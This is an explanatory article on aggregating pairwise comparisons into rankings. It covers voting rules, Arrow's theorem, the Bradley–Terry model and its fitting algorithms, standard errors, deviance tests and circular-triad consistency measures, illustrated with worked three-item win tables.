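# Turning pairwise judgements into a ranking: Bradley–Terry models, Bayesian updating and learned aggregators

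## Pairwise judgements and what a ranking made from them is for

A pairwise judgement states which of two things is better. A teacher makes one by picking the stronger of two essays, and a chess game produces one unless it is drawn. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, lists sports, studies of consumer choice and fieldwork on which animals dominate which as sources of such judgements. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, add wine tasting, university rankings, the choice of fonts and the development of large language models. People who collect pairwise judgements usually want to turn them into a score for each thing compared, a ranking of them all, or just a winner. Both statisticians and voting theorists study how to do this, and they don't always recommend the same method. From here on, an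 item is anything being compared, such as a proposal, a candidate or a piece of text, and a judge is a person or program that states which of two items is better.

### Why ask about two things at a time

The obvious alternative to pairwise judgements is to ask for grades, but people dispute which scale to use and how to combine the grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example in which five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4, and three ways of comparing the grades produce three different winners. A has the highest mean (2.6, against 2.4 for C and 1.8 for B), B has the highest median (3, against 2 for each of the others), and C beats each rival head-to-head, with three of the five voters grading it above A and three grading it above B. Voters can also exaggerate their grades. One voter in the example gives A a 2 and C a 3, and could lift C's mean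 above A's by reporting 1 and 4 instead.

A complete ranking needs no numerical scale, but putting forty essays in order is hard, and people struggle to make every distinction in a long list. Comparing two essays is much easier. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, who gave the method a theoretical basis in 1927, had people compare handwriting specimens, children's drawings and lifted weights. He needed only some attribute "about which we can think 'more' or 'less'", as he wrote in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*.

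One drawback of comparisons is the number of pairs. Twenty items make 190 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so most pairs in a large set will go unjudged. Another is that a single answer records which item a judge prefers but not by how much, so the strength of a preference has to be inferred from repeated judgements. If 12 of 15 judges prefer A to C and only 10 of 15 prefer A to B, it is reasonable to place A further from C than from B. But this inference can be wrong. If two copies of an essay differ only in a misspelt title, all 15 judges might well prefer the correct copy even though the two are almost identical.

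### The win table and the comparison graph

The raw data fit in a win table, which records how often judges chose each item over each of the others. The comparison graph has a point for each item and a link between any two items that at least one judge compared. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, draws a fuller version with two arrows between every pair, each labelled with the number of votes in that direction.

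Pairs need not have equal numbers of votes, and some may have none. If nobody compared A with C but many judges compared both with B, the votes involving B still give some information about how A compares with C. But the comparisons must link all the items, directly or through other items. If a panel compares twenty essays from one school with each other and twenty from another school with each other, but never compares essays across schools, the votes give no information about how the two sets compare. Hamilton and colleagues adopt a stricter condition from the mathematician Lester Ford: however one divides the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that won at least one vote against an item in the other. Otherwise, some of the estimated scores grow without limit.

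Here are two invented win tables for three items, with 15 votes on every pair.

| | Consistent table | Cyclic table |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10 : 5 | 7 : 8 |
| A against C | 12 : 3 | 15 : 0 |
| B against C | 10 : 5 | 7 : 8 |
| Total votes won by A, B, C | 22, 15, 8 | 22, 15, 8 |

Both tables have the same totals. In the consistent table, the majorities rank A over B, and both over C. In the cyclic table, A beats C unanimously, C beats B by one vote, and B beats A by one vote, so the majorities form a cycle. Both tables meet Ford's condition. In the cyclic table, C never beats A, but it beats B in some votes, and B beats A in some.

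A majority cycle can arise even when every judge is consistent. If one person ranks three items A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this in the eighteenth century, and it is now called Condorcet's paradox. It can't explain the cyclic table, however, because fifteen judges with complete rankings could not have produced those results. All fifteen would have to put A above C, eight would have to put B above A, and eight would have to put C above B. At least one judge would have to be in both groups of eight, and would therefore put C above A, contradicting the unanimous preference for A over C. Either at least one judge gave cyclic answers, or different judges answered about different pairs. The second is common when judges see only a few pairs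 each.

### Estimating a quality or settling a difference

A vote of 10 to 5 for A over B could mean that A is better and five judges got it wrong. It could equally mean that ten people prefer A, five prefer B, and nobody is mistaken, and the win table would be the same.

Young traces the two readings through the history of voting theory. In what he calls the rationalist view, people disagree because they misperceive the merits of the options, and the aim is to find the ordering most likely to be correct. In the relativist view, they disagree because they have different values, and the aim is a fair compromise. In one of his examples, voters judge which of three policies would reduce crime most per dollar: more police, longer sentences or training for ex-convicts. That question has a correct answer even if voters disagree about it. When a group of friends decides where to eat, however, there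 is no correct ordering of restaurants.

The purpose of a ranking changes what a good method should do. Suppose five members of a central bank vote on whether a rate rise is needed to keep inflation on target, and two of them have been right 90 percent of the time and the other three only 60 percent. If the goal is to get the answer right, Young reports, each of the reliable members should have about 5.4 times the votes of each of the others. Among friends choosing dinner, the same weighting would be unfair. The purpose also affects how to interpret a minority. If the five votes for B are errors, collecting more votes will eventually outweigh them, but if they come from people who want B, more votes will only give a more precise estimate of how many people the result disappoints.

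With two options, both purposes support majority rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that handles every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and responds positively when an option gains votes. Condorcet's jury theorem separately justifies majority rule as a way of finding the truth, provided that judges err independently and are right more often than not. With three or more options, neither argument determines a ranking by itself.

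Real data often mix error and disagreement. Thurstone worked with one judge answering the same question many times, and found that the answers varied. He then extended his method to many judges answering once each, which he thought safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. People's choices can also be a poor guide to what they want. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives the example of doctors whose prescribing shifts over the day as they tire, so their choices partly reflect fatigue.

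### Rules for turning votes into a ranking

The Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, ranks items by the number of pairwise votes they win in total, when every pair has the same number of votes. It gives A 22, B 15 and C 8 on both tables, and so the order A, B, C both times. (Borda himself had voters rank all the candidates and gave each candidate a point for every rival below it on a ballot, which comes to the same total.)

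Copeland's rule scores each item by contests rather than votes, taking the number of items it beats by majority minus the number that beat it. On the consistent table, A scores 2, B scores 0 and C scores −2, while on the cyclic table all three score 0.

A Condorcet winner is an item that beats every other item by majority. The consistent table has one, A, but the cyclic table has none, because A loses to B by 8 to 7 despite its 22 votes.

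The Kemeny ranking is the ordering that agrees with the most pairwise votes. On the consistent table that is A, B, C, which agrees with 32 of the 45 votes. On the cyclic table, A, C, B and B, A, C tie at 30. When three items form a cycle, the Kemeny ranking contradicts only the narrowest majority, and here two majorities are tied for narrowest. The Borda order for the cyclic table, A, B, C, agrees with 29 votes, one fewer than the Kemeny rankings.

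The rules can disagree even when there is no cycle. Condorcet constructed a case with 81 voters and three candidates, Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, which makes him the Condorcet winner. But Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12, so he has more total votes across his two comparisons, 109 to Peter's 101. Condorcet thought it absurd that votes about Jack should decide between Peter and Paul. The best-known reply comes from the mathematician Donald Saari, who noticed that 33 of the 81 voters form symmetrical cycles. He treats these voters as cancelling out, which leaves 48 who prefer Paul to Peter by 28 to 20.

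The disagreement continues, and part of it seems to be about what the ranking is for. If votes are imperfect readings of quality, then Paul's large win over Jack is evidence about Paul, and it would be strange to ignore it. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) points out that Borda's rule sometimes gives the better estimate of which option is best, even on Condorcet's assumption that voters are trying to find the right answer and sometimes fail. If votes are instead claims by people who will have to live with the result, the majority that prefers Peter to Paul has a fair complaint when Jack's presence on the ballot makes Peter lose.

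### Axioms, and why no rule meets all of them

Without a true ranking to check against, we have to judge a rule by its behaviour. Voting theorists do this with axioms, which are general requirements on how the output depends on the votes.

*Anonymity* means that the result depends only on how many voters gave each answer, not on who they were. *Neutrality* is the same requirement for the items. If you swap the labels A and B throughout the data, they should swap places in the result. All the rules above satisfy both, as long as nobody breaks ties by name. Weighting judges by their track record violates anonymity on purpose, and a rule that keeps the status quo unless two thirds vote against it violates neutrality.

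*Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one item to another, the preferred item ranks higher. In the cyclic table this applies to A and C, because A beat C 15 to 0. The Borda order and both Kemeny rankings meet the requirement, but Copeland's three-way tie doesn't. Copeland's rule always meets it when every judge supplies a complete ranking, so results about complete rankings don't always carry over to collections of separate pairwise votes.

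*Pairwise majority consistency* requires the output to follow the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form a ranking. It requires the ranking A, B, C for the consistent table and places no constraint on the cyclic one. The Kemeny ranking always satisfies this condition, but the Borda count doesn't always, as in the Peter and Paul example.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the order of two items depend only on the votes about those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with an example how the Borda count breaks this requirement. Fifteen people rank four options, and option z leads option x by 52 points to 51. One person then moves the other two options on their ballot, still ranking x above z, and x now leads z by 52 to 51. Breaking the requirement lets people vote strategically and lets whoever controls the list of options influence the result.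 It is much less of a fault when the aim is to estimate a quality, for the same reason that Paul's votes against Jack were worth counting.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives and not simply following one person. For example, majority voting on every pair satisfies independence but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, but violates independence.

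### Where the methods came from

Borda presented his rule to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770. Condorcet attacked it in his *Essay* of 1785, where he treated votes as fallible judgements and asked which outcome was most likely to be right. The statistical work on comparisons began separately, in psychology and chess. Thurstone published his law of comparative judgement in 1927. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed a way to rate chess players from incomplete tournaments. He gave each player a positive strength and set a player's chance of winning a game to their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. The idea received little attention until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now called the Bradley–Terry model.

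Three families of methods turn a win table into a ranking. Bradley–Terry methods find the single set of scores that makes the observed votes most probable. Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution over scores or rankings and update it with each vote, so they give both an order and a measure of its uncertainty. In the third family, a trained model does some or all of the combining. It may score items that nobody compared, predict the answers of people whom nobody asked, or take the votes as input and return the winner directly.

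## Fitting scores with the Bradley–Terry model

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge who compares items i and j, with strengths pᵢ and pⱼ, picks i with probability

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

If A has strength 4 and C has strength 1, judges pick A four times in five. An item's score is the natural logarithm of its strength, sᵢ = ln pᵢ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by pᵢ gives the same model in terms of scores:

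P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

This is the logistic function of the score difference, an S-shaped curve. Two items with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 0.69 gives the higher-scoring item a 67 percent chance of winning, a lead of 1.39 gives it 80 percent, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent.

Doubling every strength changes none of these probabilities, and neither does adding the same number to every score. The votes therefore determine only the differences between scores, and whoever fits the model must set the overall level by convention. Newman sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so an item's strength is its odds of beating an average item. Strengths in the ratio 4:2:1 then become 2, 1 and 0.5. Others set one item's score to zero. Under any convention, three poor essays and three excellent ones, fitted separately, could both have strengths in the ratio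 4:2:1.

### The most probable scores

Let wᵢⱼ be the number of votes that i won against j, nᵢⱼ the total number of votes on that pair, and Wᵢ the number of votes that i won altogether. If the votes are independent of each other once the strengths are given, the probability of all the observed votes is the product of their separate probabilities:

L = ∏ [pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)]^wᵢⱼ.

This is the likelihood, and the maximum-likelihood fit is the set of strengths that makes it as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

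ln L = Σ Wᵢsᵢ − Σ nᵢⱼ ln(pᵢ + pⱼ),

where the first sum runs over items and the second over pairs. The votes now appear only as each item's total wins and the number of votes on each pair. It no longer matters which opponents an item beat.

At the maximum, a small change in any score leaves ln L unchanged. Differentiating with respect to sᵢ and setting the result to zero gives

Wᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

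The right-hand side is item i's expected number of wins under the model, so at the best fit each item's expected wins equal its observed wins. Strengths of 4:2:1 meet this condition for the consistent table. A's expected wins are 15 × 4/6 = 10 against B and 15 × 4/5 = 12 against C, and the total of 22 matches its observed wins. The model also matches every pair exactly here, which almost never happens with real data. These strengths make the 45 votes nearly 100 times more probable than equal strengths would. Because ln L is concave in the scores, a search cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

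Hamilton and colleagues argue that matching expected to observed wins overlooks the bias that a finite number of results can introduce. For example, a team that has won all four of its games would have to expect to win every time. Hamilton and colleagues are responding to a defence of matching from the literature on sports rankings, which asks how anyone could claim, on the results alone, that a team should have expected more wins than it got.

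### Computing the fit

In general, no formula gives the strengths directly, so programs find them by repeated correction. Zermelo's method from 1929 rearranges the condition above into

new pᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)].

You start with any positive strengths, put them into the right-hand side to get new ones, and repeat. For the consistent table, if all strengths start at 1, the denominator for each item is 15/2 + 15/2 = 15, so the new strengths are 22/15 = 1.47 for A, 15/15 = 1 for B and 8/15 = 0.53 for C.

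Newman's version treats wins and losses separately:

new pᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ pⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)].

From the same starting strengths, A's new strength is (10/2 + 12/2) / (5/2 + 3/2) = 2.75. The two methods approach the same solution through different intermediate values. The table gives the strengths of A, B and C after each pass, scaled so that B's is 1.

| Pass | Zermelo, all items at once | Newman, all items at once | Newman, one item at a time |
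|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 : 1 : 0.53 | 2.75 : 1 : 0.36 | 1.64 : 1 : 0.46 |
| 2 | 1.71 : 1 : 0.49 | 1.77 : 1 : 0.56 | 2.05 : 1 : 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.85 : 1 : 0.49 | 2.11 : 1 : 0.47 | 1.99 : 1 : 0.50 |
| Limit | 2 : 1 : 0.5 | 2 : 1 : 0.5 | 2 : 1 : 0.5 |

All three columns converge to 4:2:1. Zermelo's method approaches it slowly. Newman's method overshoots and swings back when it updates all the items together. When each update instead uses the strengths already revised in that pass, it gets very close by the third pass.

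Newman's method can fail to converge if it updates all the strengths at once. If there are only two items and A beats B by 10 to 5, the formula sets A's strength to twice B's and B's to half of A's. When both strengths start at 1, the first simultaneous update gives 2 for A and 0.5 for B, and the second returns both to 1. The updates alternate between these two results forever instead of reaching the correct ratio of 2:1. Updating A first, then using its new strength to update B, gives 2 and 1 in a single pass.

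Han, Lu and Xu (2026) show in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that this is a general problem. Simultaneous updating can fail when the items fall into two groups and judges compare only items from different groups. For example, the items might be pupils and test questions, with a correct answer counting as a win for the pupil. Simultaneous updating also failed in their test with 20 items arranged in a circle, where each item had won every vote against the next. Updating one item at a time converged in both cases, as Zermelo's method does, and on their two-group data it was 7 to 17 times faster than Zermelo's method, depending on the order in which the program updated the items.

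Newman measured the speed-up by counting how many passes each method needed before every item's probability of beating an average item was within one millionth of its final value. On simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's method took about 1,270 passes and Newman's took 12. The counts were 911 and 22 in a study where people judged which of two faces looked older, using 9,097 photographs, and 49 and 15 on a season of American football plays. The speed-up matters little for a small table, which standard statistical software can fit because the model is a special case of logistic regression.

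### Items that win every vote

Ford proved in 1957 that a best fit with finite scores exists only if every group of items has at least one win against the items outside it. If A had won all 30 of its votes, 15 against B and 15 against C, this condition would fail because the group of B and C would have no win against A.

If B and C have strength 1 and A has strength 10, the probability that A wins all 30 votes is about 6 percent. At strength 100 it is 74 percent, and at strength 1,000 it is 97 percent. Every increase in A's strength raises the likelihood, so there is no best value. In Newman's formula, A's lack of losses makes the denominator zero, and its strength becomes infinite in one pass. Zermelo's method keeps raising the strength without reaching a final value. This can be misleading, because a program that stops after a fixed number of passes will print a large but finite score that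 depends on that number.

Checking for unbeaten items is not enough. If four strong chess players sometimes beat each other but always beat four weaker ones, each strong player may have losses, yet the gap between the two groups' fitted scores still grows without limit. A unanimous vote on one pair does not by itself make scores diverge, since the cyclic table has one and its fitted scores are finite.

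The simplest remedy is to remove the items that cause the problem. Newman dropped three of 66 monkeys from a study of dominance for this reason. Removing an unbeaten item is awkward, though, if the purpose is to find the best one. Adding a prior distribution gives every item a finite score, so none has to be removed.

### How certain the scores are

A's estimated lead over B on the consistent table is ln 2 = 0.69. To judge whether this lead could be due to chance, we need its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if new judges voted on the same items.

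Each pair contributes information equal to nᵢⱼ × P(i beats j) × P(j beats i). Votes add the most information when the contest is close, because the product of the two probabilities is largest at 50:50. A–B contributes 15 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 3.33, B–C also contributes 3.33, and A–C contributes 15 × 4/5 × 1/5 = 2.4.

The direct votes between A and B alone give the difference in their scores a variance of 1/3.33 = 0.30 and a standard error of √0.30 = 0.55. The votes involving C add information, which combines in the same way as conductances in an electrical circuit. The route from A to C to B contributes 1 / (1/2.4 + 1/3.33) = 1.40, which brings the total information to 4.73. The variance falls to 0.21 and the standard error to 0.46.

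A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −0.21 to 1.59. This corresponds to a 45 to 83 percent chance that A beats B in a vote. The 45 votes therefore do not establish that A is better than B, but they are reasonable evidence that A is better than C, since that difference is 1.39 with a standard error of 0.50. If further votes fell in the same proportions, the interval between A and B would exclude zero after about 26 votes on each pair, instead of 15. These intervals rely on a large-sample approximation and are rough with so few votes. They also assume independent votes, so if 15 people copied each other's answers, the formula would give the same standard error when the true one was much larger.

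The cyclic table gives the same results, because ln L depends only on the win totals and the number of votes on each pair, and both are unchanged. The strengths are again 4:2:1, A leads B by 0.69, and the standard error is 0.46. But the model predicts that A beats B by 10 votes to 5, when A actually lost 7 to 8, and that C wins three votes against A, when C won none.

The standard errors measure how much the estimates would vary if the model were true. The calculation uses the fitted probabilities but not how far the votes depart from them, so a bad fit doesn't increase the standard errors. Detecting a bad fit requires a separate test.

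### Why the logistic curve

Many curves other than the logistic rise from 0 to 1, and the data rarely rule them all out. The usual arguments for the logistic curve start from a property that the probabilities should have.

Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that Bradley–Terry is the only model in which each item's number of wins contains all the information the votes give about the strengths. This property is attractive for a league table, since a team can see that only its wins count. It also means that the fitted strengths are the same for the consistent table and the cyclic one.

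Another argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is greatest when the outcomes are equally likely. Suppose we want win probabilities that reproduce the totals of 22, 15 and 8 while assuming as little else as possible. If A beats B with probability x, the totals require that B beats C with probability x and A beats C with probability 22/15 − x. Any x from 7/15 to 1 is consistent with these totals. The voting shares in the consistent table correspond to x = 10/15, and those in the cyclic table to x = 7/15. Entropy is greatest at x = 10/15, which is the Bradley–Terry solution. Hamilton and colleagues trace the general result to work by Henery in 1986 and Joe in 1988.

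The psychologist Duncan Luce offered a third argument in 1959, based on how people choose. His choice axiom requires that the relative chance of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. If people choose tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice may reduce both shares but must leave their ratio at two to one. Any set of choice probabilities that satisfies the axiom can be written in terms of strengths, and with two options this gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

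These arguments don't prove that judges behave as the model assumes. The entropy argument assumes that we should match only the totals, and its answer would change if we also required the probabilities to match each majority. Luce doubted that maximum entropy was a suitable principle for studying choice. In a well-known counterexample to his own axiom, travellers split evenly between a car and a red bus. Adding an otherwise identical blue bus should mostly divide the bus passengers, but the axiom requires it to take the same share of the drivers as of the red-bus passengers.

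For pairwise votes, the axiom implies that odds multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A should beat C by 4 to 1. The consistent table follows this rule. In the cyclic table, the odds are 7 to 8 for A against B and for B against C, so C should be slightly ahead of A, but A beat C 15 to 0.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's restriction by counting parameters. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model has only 99 free parameters. This restriction lets the model make use of sparse data, but also prevents it from representing a game like rock–paper–scissors.

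### Models that change one assumption

*Thurstone–Mosteller* replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. It follows Thurstone's idea that a judge's impression of an item varies from one look to the next, and that the judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If an impression is an average of many small stimuli, its variation is approximately normal. Thompson and Singh showed in 1967 that if it depends on the largest stimulus instead, the result is the Bradley–Terry model.

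In practice the logistic and normal fits are usually very similar, as Hamilton and colleagues note. On the consistent table, the normal curve gives A a 66.4 percent chance against B and an 80.2 percent chance against C, compared with 66.7 and 80.0 for the logistic curve. The difference is larger for mismatches. Where the logistic curve gives the weaker item one chance in 150, a normal curve scaled to agree on close contests gives it about one in 900. The normal fit also depends somewhat on which opponents an item beat. The gap between neighbouring items, in the normal model's own units, is 0.42 on the consistent table and 0.44 on the cyclic one, which is hardly enough to reveal the cycle.

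*Tie models* allow a judge to say that neither item is better. The simplest treatment counts a tie as half a win for each side, but that discards the information that the contest was close. Davidson's model of 1970 adds a third outcome whose weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

P(tie) = 2ν√(pᵢpⱼ) / (pᵢ + pⱼ + 2ν√(pᵢpⱼ)).

The number ν sets how common ties are, and the program estimates it along with the strengths. If ν is 1/2, equal items tie a third of the time. An item four times as strong as its rival wins with probability 4/7, ties with probability 2/7 and loses with probability 1/7, so it still wins four times as often as it loses. Rao and Kupper's 1967 model instead assumes that judges can't detect differences below some threshold. If equal items again tie a third of the time, the stronger item in the same example wins six times as often as it loses, so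 the strengths from the two models don't mean quite the same thing.

*Plackett–Luce* extends the model to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge repeatedly picks the best of the remaining items, each with probability proportional to its strength. If A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, while the reverse ranking has probability 1/21. Newman's approach to computation also works for this model. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) reports that the approach needed roughly 5 to 400 times fewer passes than the Zermelo-style method in tests that included results from the football World Cup and the Champions League.

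An alternative is to break each list into pairs and fit the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Fang and colleagues describe this as a legitimate way to estimate the scores, but the pairs from one list are not independent. A judge who ranks A over B and B over C must also rank A over C. Treating the three comparisons as independent makes the usual standard errors unreliable.

*Rank Centrality* computes the Bradley–Terry strengths without maximising the likelihood. It uses a random walk between items. Each step picks a possible opponent of the current item at random, and the walk moves there with a probability equal to the share of votes the opponent won against the current item. Otherwise it stays put. The walk spends more time at items that win often, especially against other strong items, and the share of time it spends at each item serves as that item's strength.

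On the consistent table, the walker spends time at A, B and C in the ratio 4:2:1, which is exactly the maximum-likelihood answer. On the cyclic table, the order is the same but the ratio is about 4.3:2.8:1. B gains because it won some of its votes against A. Fang and colleagues explain that Rank Centrality is the first step of a longer procedure, which recalculates the walker's movements from the latest strengths and eventually reaches the maximum-likelihood fit. The two methods agree when the data closely follow the model but can differ otherwise.

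### How many comparisons a large ranking needs

With a fixed set of items, standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so halving them takes four times as many votes. The number needed depends mainly on how close the items' scores are. If the only evidence is direct votes between two items, it takes about 36 to show that one is better when it wins two thirds of the time, and about 385 when it wins 55 percent of the time.

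The problem is harder when the number of items grows too, because each new item adds another score to estimate. In 1999, Simons and Yao gave the first proof that the fit still works in this case, for tournaments in which everyone plays everyone. In later proofs, researchers assume that each pair has the same small chance of being compared, and study how small that chance can be while the largest error in any score still shrinks towards zero as items are added.

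According to Fang and colleagues, a proof from 2020 required each of n items to meet a number of opponents on the order of (ln n)³, and work from 2019 and 2022 reduced this to the order of ln n. For 1,000 items, (ln n)³ is about 330 and ln n is about 7. Seven opponents each would mean roughly 3,500 pairs out of 499,500. No method could do much better with randomly chosen pairs, because with fewer comparisons some items would probably have none. But these results describe how the requirement grows and leave out a constant factor, so they don't show that seven comparisons per essay are enough. They also assume that the strongest item is not too many times stronger than the weakest, and that pairs are chosen without regard to strength, which isn't true of a chess site that matches players of similar rating.

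Real comparisons are rarely spread evenly across pairs. The men's tennis results that Fang and colleagues examined include over 125,000 matches going back to 1980, but players mostly faced others of their own era. Any comparison between a champion of the early 1990s and one of the 2010s therefore depends on a chain of matches through players whose careers overlapped. More matches within each era would do little for that comparison because, in the circuit calculation, adding conductance at the two ends can't make up for a thin wire in the middle. Someone who can choose which pairs to ask about should therefore put votes where the comparison graph is weakly connected. There is still no general theory of how accurate the fit is on uneven graphs.

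The number of votes per item varies widely between language-model datasets. In the survey, Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, has 136,000 votes on 53 models, or about 5,000 votes for each. HH-RLHF, a collection of paired chatbot replies, has 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 texts, so a typical text appears only once. That is too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each text, because a text that appears once has either won or lost its only vote. Researchers who use such data instead fit a single function that computes a score from the text.

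## Checking whether the scores fit and whether the ranking is stable

The consistent table and the cyclic table get the same Bradley–Terry scores and standard errors, so anyone who fits the model should also check how well it describes the votes, how coherent the judgements are and how easily the ranking changes.

### Comparing predicted votes with real ones

The usual measure of misfit is the deviance. If item i won wᵢⱼ votes against j and the model predicts mᵢⱼ, then

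D = 2 Σ wᵢⱼ ln(wᵢⱼ / mᵢⱼ),

where the sum covers both directions of every pair and a count of zero adds nothing. The deviance is zero when every prediction is exact, as it is for the consistent table. In the cyclic table, A–B contributes 2 × [7 ln(7/10) + 8 ln(8/5)] = 2.53, B–C contributes the same, and A–C contributes 2 × 15 ln(15/12) = 6.69. The total is 11.75.

If the model is true, D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of compared pairs minus the number of free scores, which here is 3 − 2 = 1. A deviance of 11.75 or more would then occur about 6 times in 10,000, so we reject the model. The approximation is rough with so few votes, but Pearson's older statistic, which adds up (observed − predicted)² / predicted, leads to the same conclusion, with a value of 9.15 and a probability of about 25 in 10,000.

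The differences between predicted and actual votes on individual pairs show where the model fails. In the cyclic table, A won three votes fewer than predicted against B, B won three fewer against C, and C won three fewer against A. The fit matches every item's vote total, so each item's differences cancel out, and whatever the model leaves unexplained always forms cycles. In a larger table, an item with large differences on many pairs may have a quality that matters against some rivals and not others.

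The deviance test has two practical limits. With hundreds of thousands of votes, it will reject almost any model, so the size of the errors matters more than the p-value. If the model predicts that an item will win 66 percent of the time and it actually wins 64 percent, the ranking will probably be fine. When each pair has only one vote, the deviance depends only on the fitted probabilities, so it can't show how well the model fits. A better check in that case is to hold back some votes, fit the model to the rest, and see whether items with a predicted 70 percent chance of winning win about 70 percent of the held-back votes.

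### Which assumption failed

Bradley–Terry assumes that items have a consistent order and that a particular curve links scores to votes. The first assumption can be tested without the second by checking for *strong stochastic transitivity*. This requires that if A has at least an even chance of beating B, and B has at least an even chance of beating C, then A's chance of beating C is at least as large as either of those chances. The weak version requires only that A have at least an even chance of beating C. Bradley–Terry always satisfies the strong version, but so do many other models.

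Condorcet's example of Peter, Paul and Jack appears to violate strong stochastic transitivity. Peter gets 51 percent of the vote against Paul, and Paul gets 85 percent against Jack, so Peter should get at least 85 percent against Jack, but he gets only 74. However, Peter beats Paul by a single vote. If the 81 voters are a sample from a larger population that slightly prefers Paul, the condition holds, because Paul then needs at least 74 percent against Jack and gets 85.

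To test the condition formally, you find the set of probabilities that makes the votes most probable while satisfying the condition, then compute the deviance from that set. The usual chi-squared table doesn't apply because the condition consists of inequalities. Instead, you can simulate votes from that set and count how often they produce a deviance at least as large as the real one.

For Condorcet's voters the deviance is about 0.01. For the cyclic table it is about 0.13, and the best fit has A barely ahead of B, B barely ahead of C, and A always beating C. The votes in the cyclic table are therefore strong evidence against Bradley–Terry but almost no evidence against a consistent order A, B, C. Their majorities form a cycle, but two of those majorities are only 8 to 7, too narrow to establish that the cycle is real. Judges might vote like this if they couldn't see a small difference in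 quality but could easily see one twice as large.

### Learning the curve from the votes

When the order is sound and only the logistic curve is wrong, one can estimate the curve along with the scores. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, alternates between two steps. The first fits the scores using the current curve, starting with the logistic. The second holds the scores fixed and finds the curve that best matches the observed win rates, requiring that it never fall as the score gap grows and that the two items' chances of winning add up to one.

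In the cyclic table, neighbouring items have fitted scores 0.69 apart, but the higher-scoring item won only 7 votes in 15. The new curve can't go below one half at that gap, so it stays at one half. It rises to 1 at a gap of 1.39, which is the gap between A and C.

| Pair | Votes | Logistic prediction | Isotonic prediction after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7 : 8 | 10 : 5 | 7.5 : 7.5 |
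| A against C | 15 : 0 | 12 : 3 | 15 : 0 |
| B against C | 7 : 8 | 10 : 5 | 7.5 : 7.5 |

The fit is now nearly perfect, but a curve this flexible should fit most tables of three items, so the close fit is weak evidence that the curve is right. The curve also implies that C can never beat A, and 15 votes are little evidence for such a strong claim. Because the model can predict an even contest between items with different scores, Yamasaki ranks items by their predicted wins against all the others instead of by score.

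Yamasaki tested the method on one season each of English football, American baseball and men's tennis, fitting it to some pairs of opponents and predicting the results of the rest. It helped most in tennis, where 457 players had met in only 2,522 of 104,196 possible pairings. With 30 percent of those 2,522 pairings used for fitting, the mean squared error fell from 0.40 to 0.34, but with 90 percent it fell only from 0.254 to 0.253. In football, the method did slightly worse than ordinary Bradley–Terry when fitted to half of the pairings or more.

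On the tennis data, both methods had an average error above 0.25 at every split. Predicting 50 percent for every match would have done better, with an error of at most 0.25. The ordinary fit gives extreme scores to players with few matches, and the new curve corrects some of this. A prior that pulls uncertain scores towards the average would address the problem more directly. The isotonic model also ranked opponents slightly better in most of the tests, but partly because it can rank players as tied when there is little data.

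### Counting circular judgements

A different check needs no scores at all. In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting circular triads, which are sets of three items on which a judge's own preferences form a cycle. If a judge compares every pair of n items once and item i wins sᵢ comparisons, the number of circular triads is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The coefficient of consistency, ζ, is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of circular triads (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). T_max is the largest number possible, which is (n³ − n)/24 for odd n and (n³ − 4n)/24 for even n. Suppose five essays win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons. They form 10 triads. An essay with w wins beats both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 triads, which adds up to 8 across the five essays, so the remaining 2 triads are circular. T_max is 5, so ζ is 0.6. ζ is 1 when the answers are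 perfectly transitive, and close to 0 when they are coin flips and there are many items.

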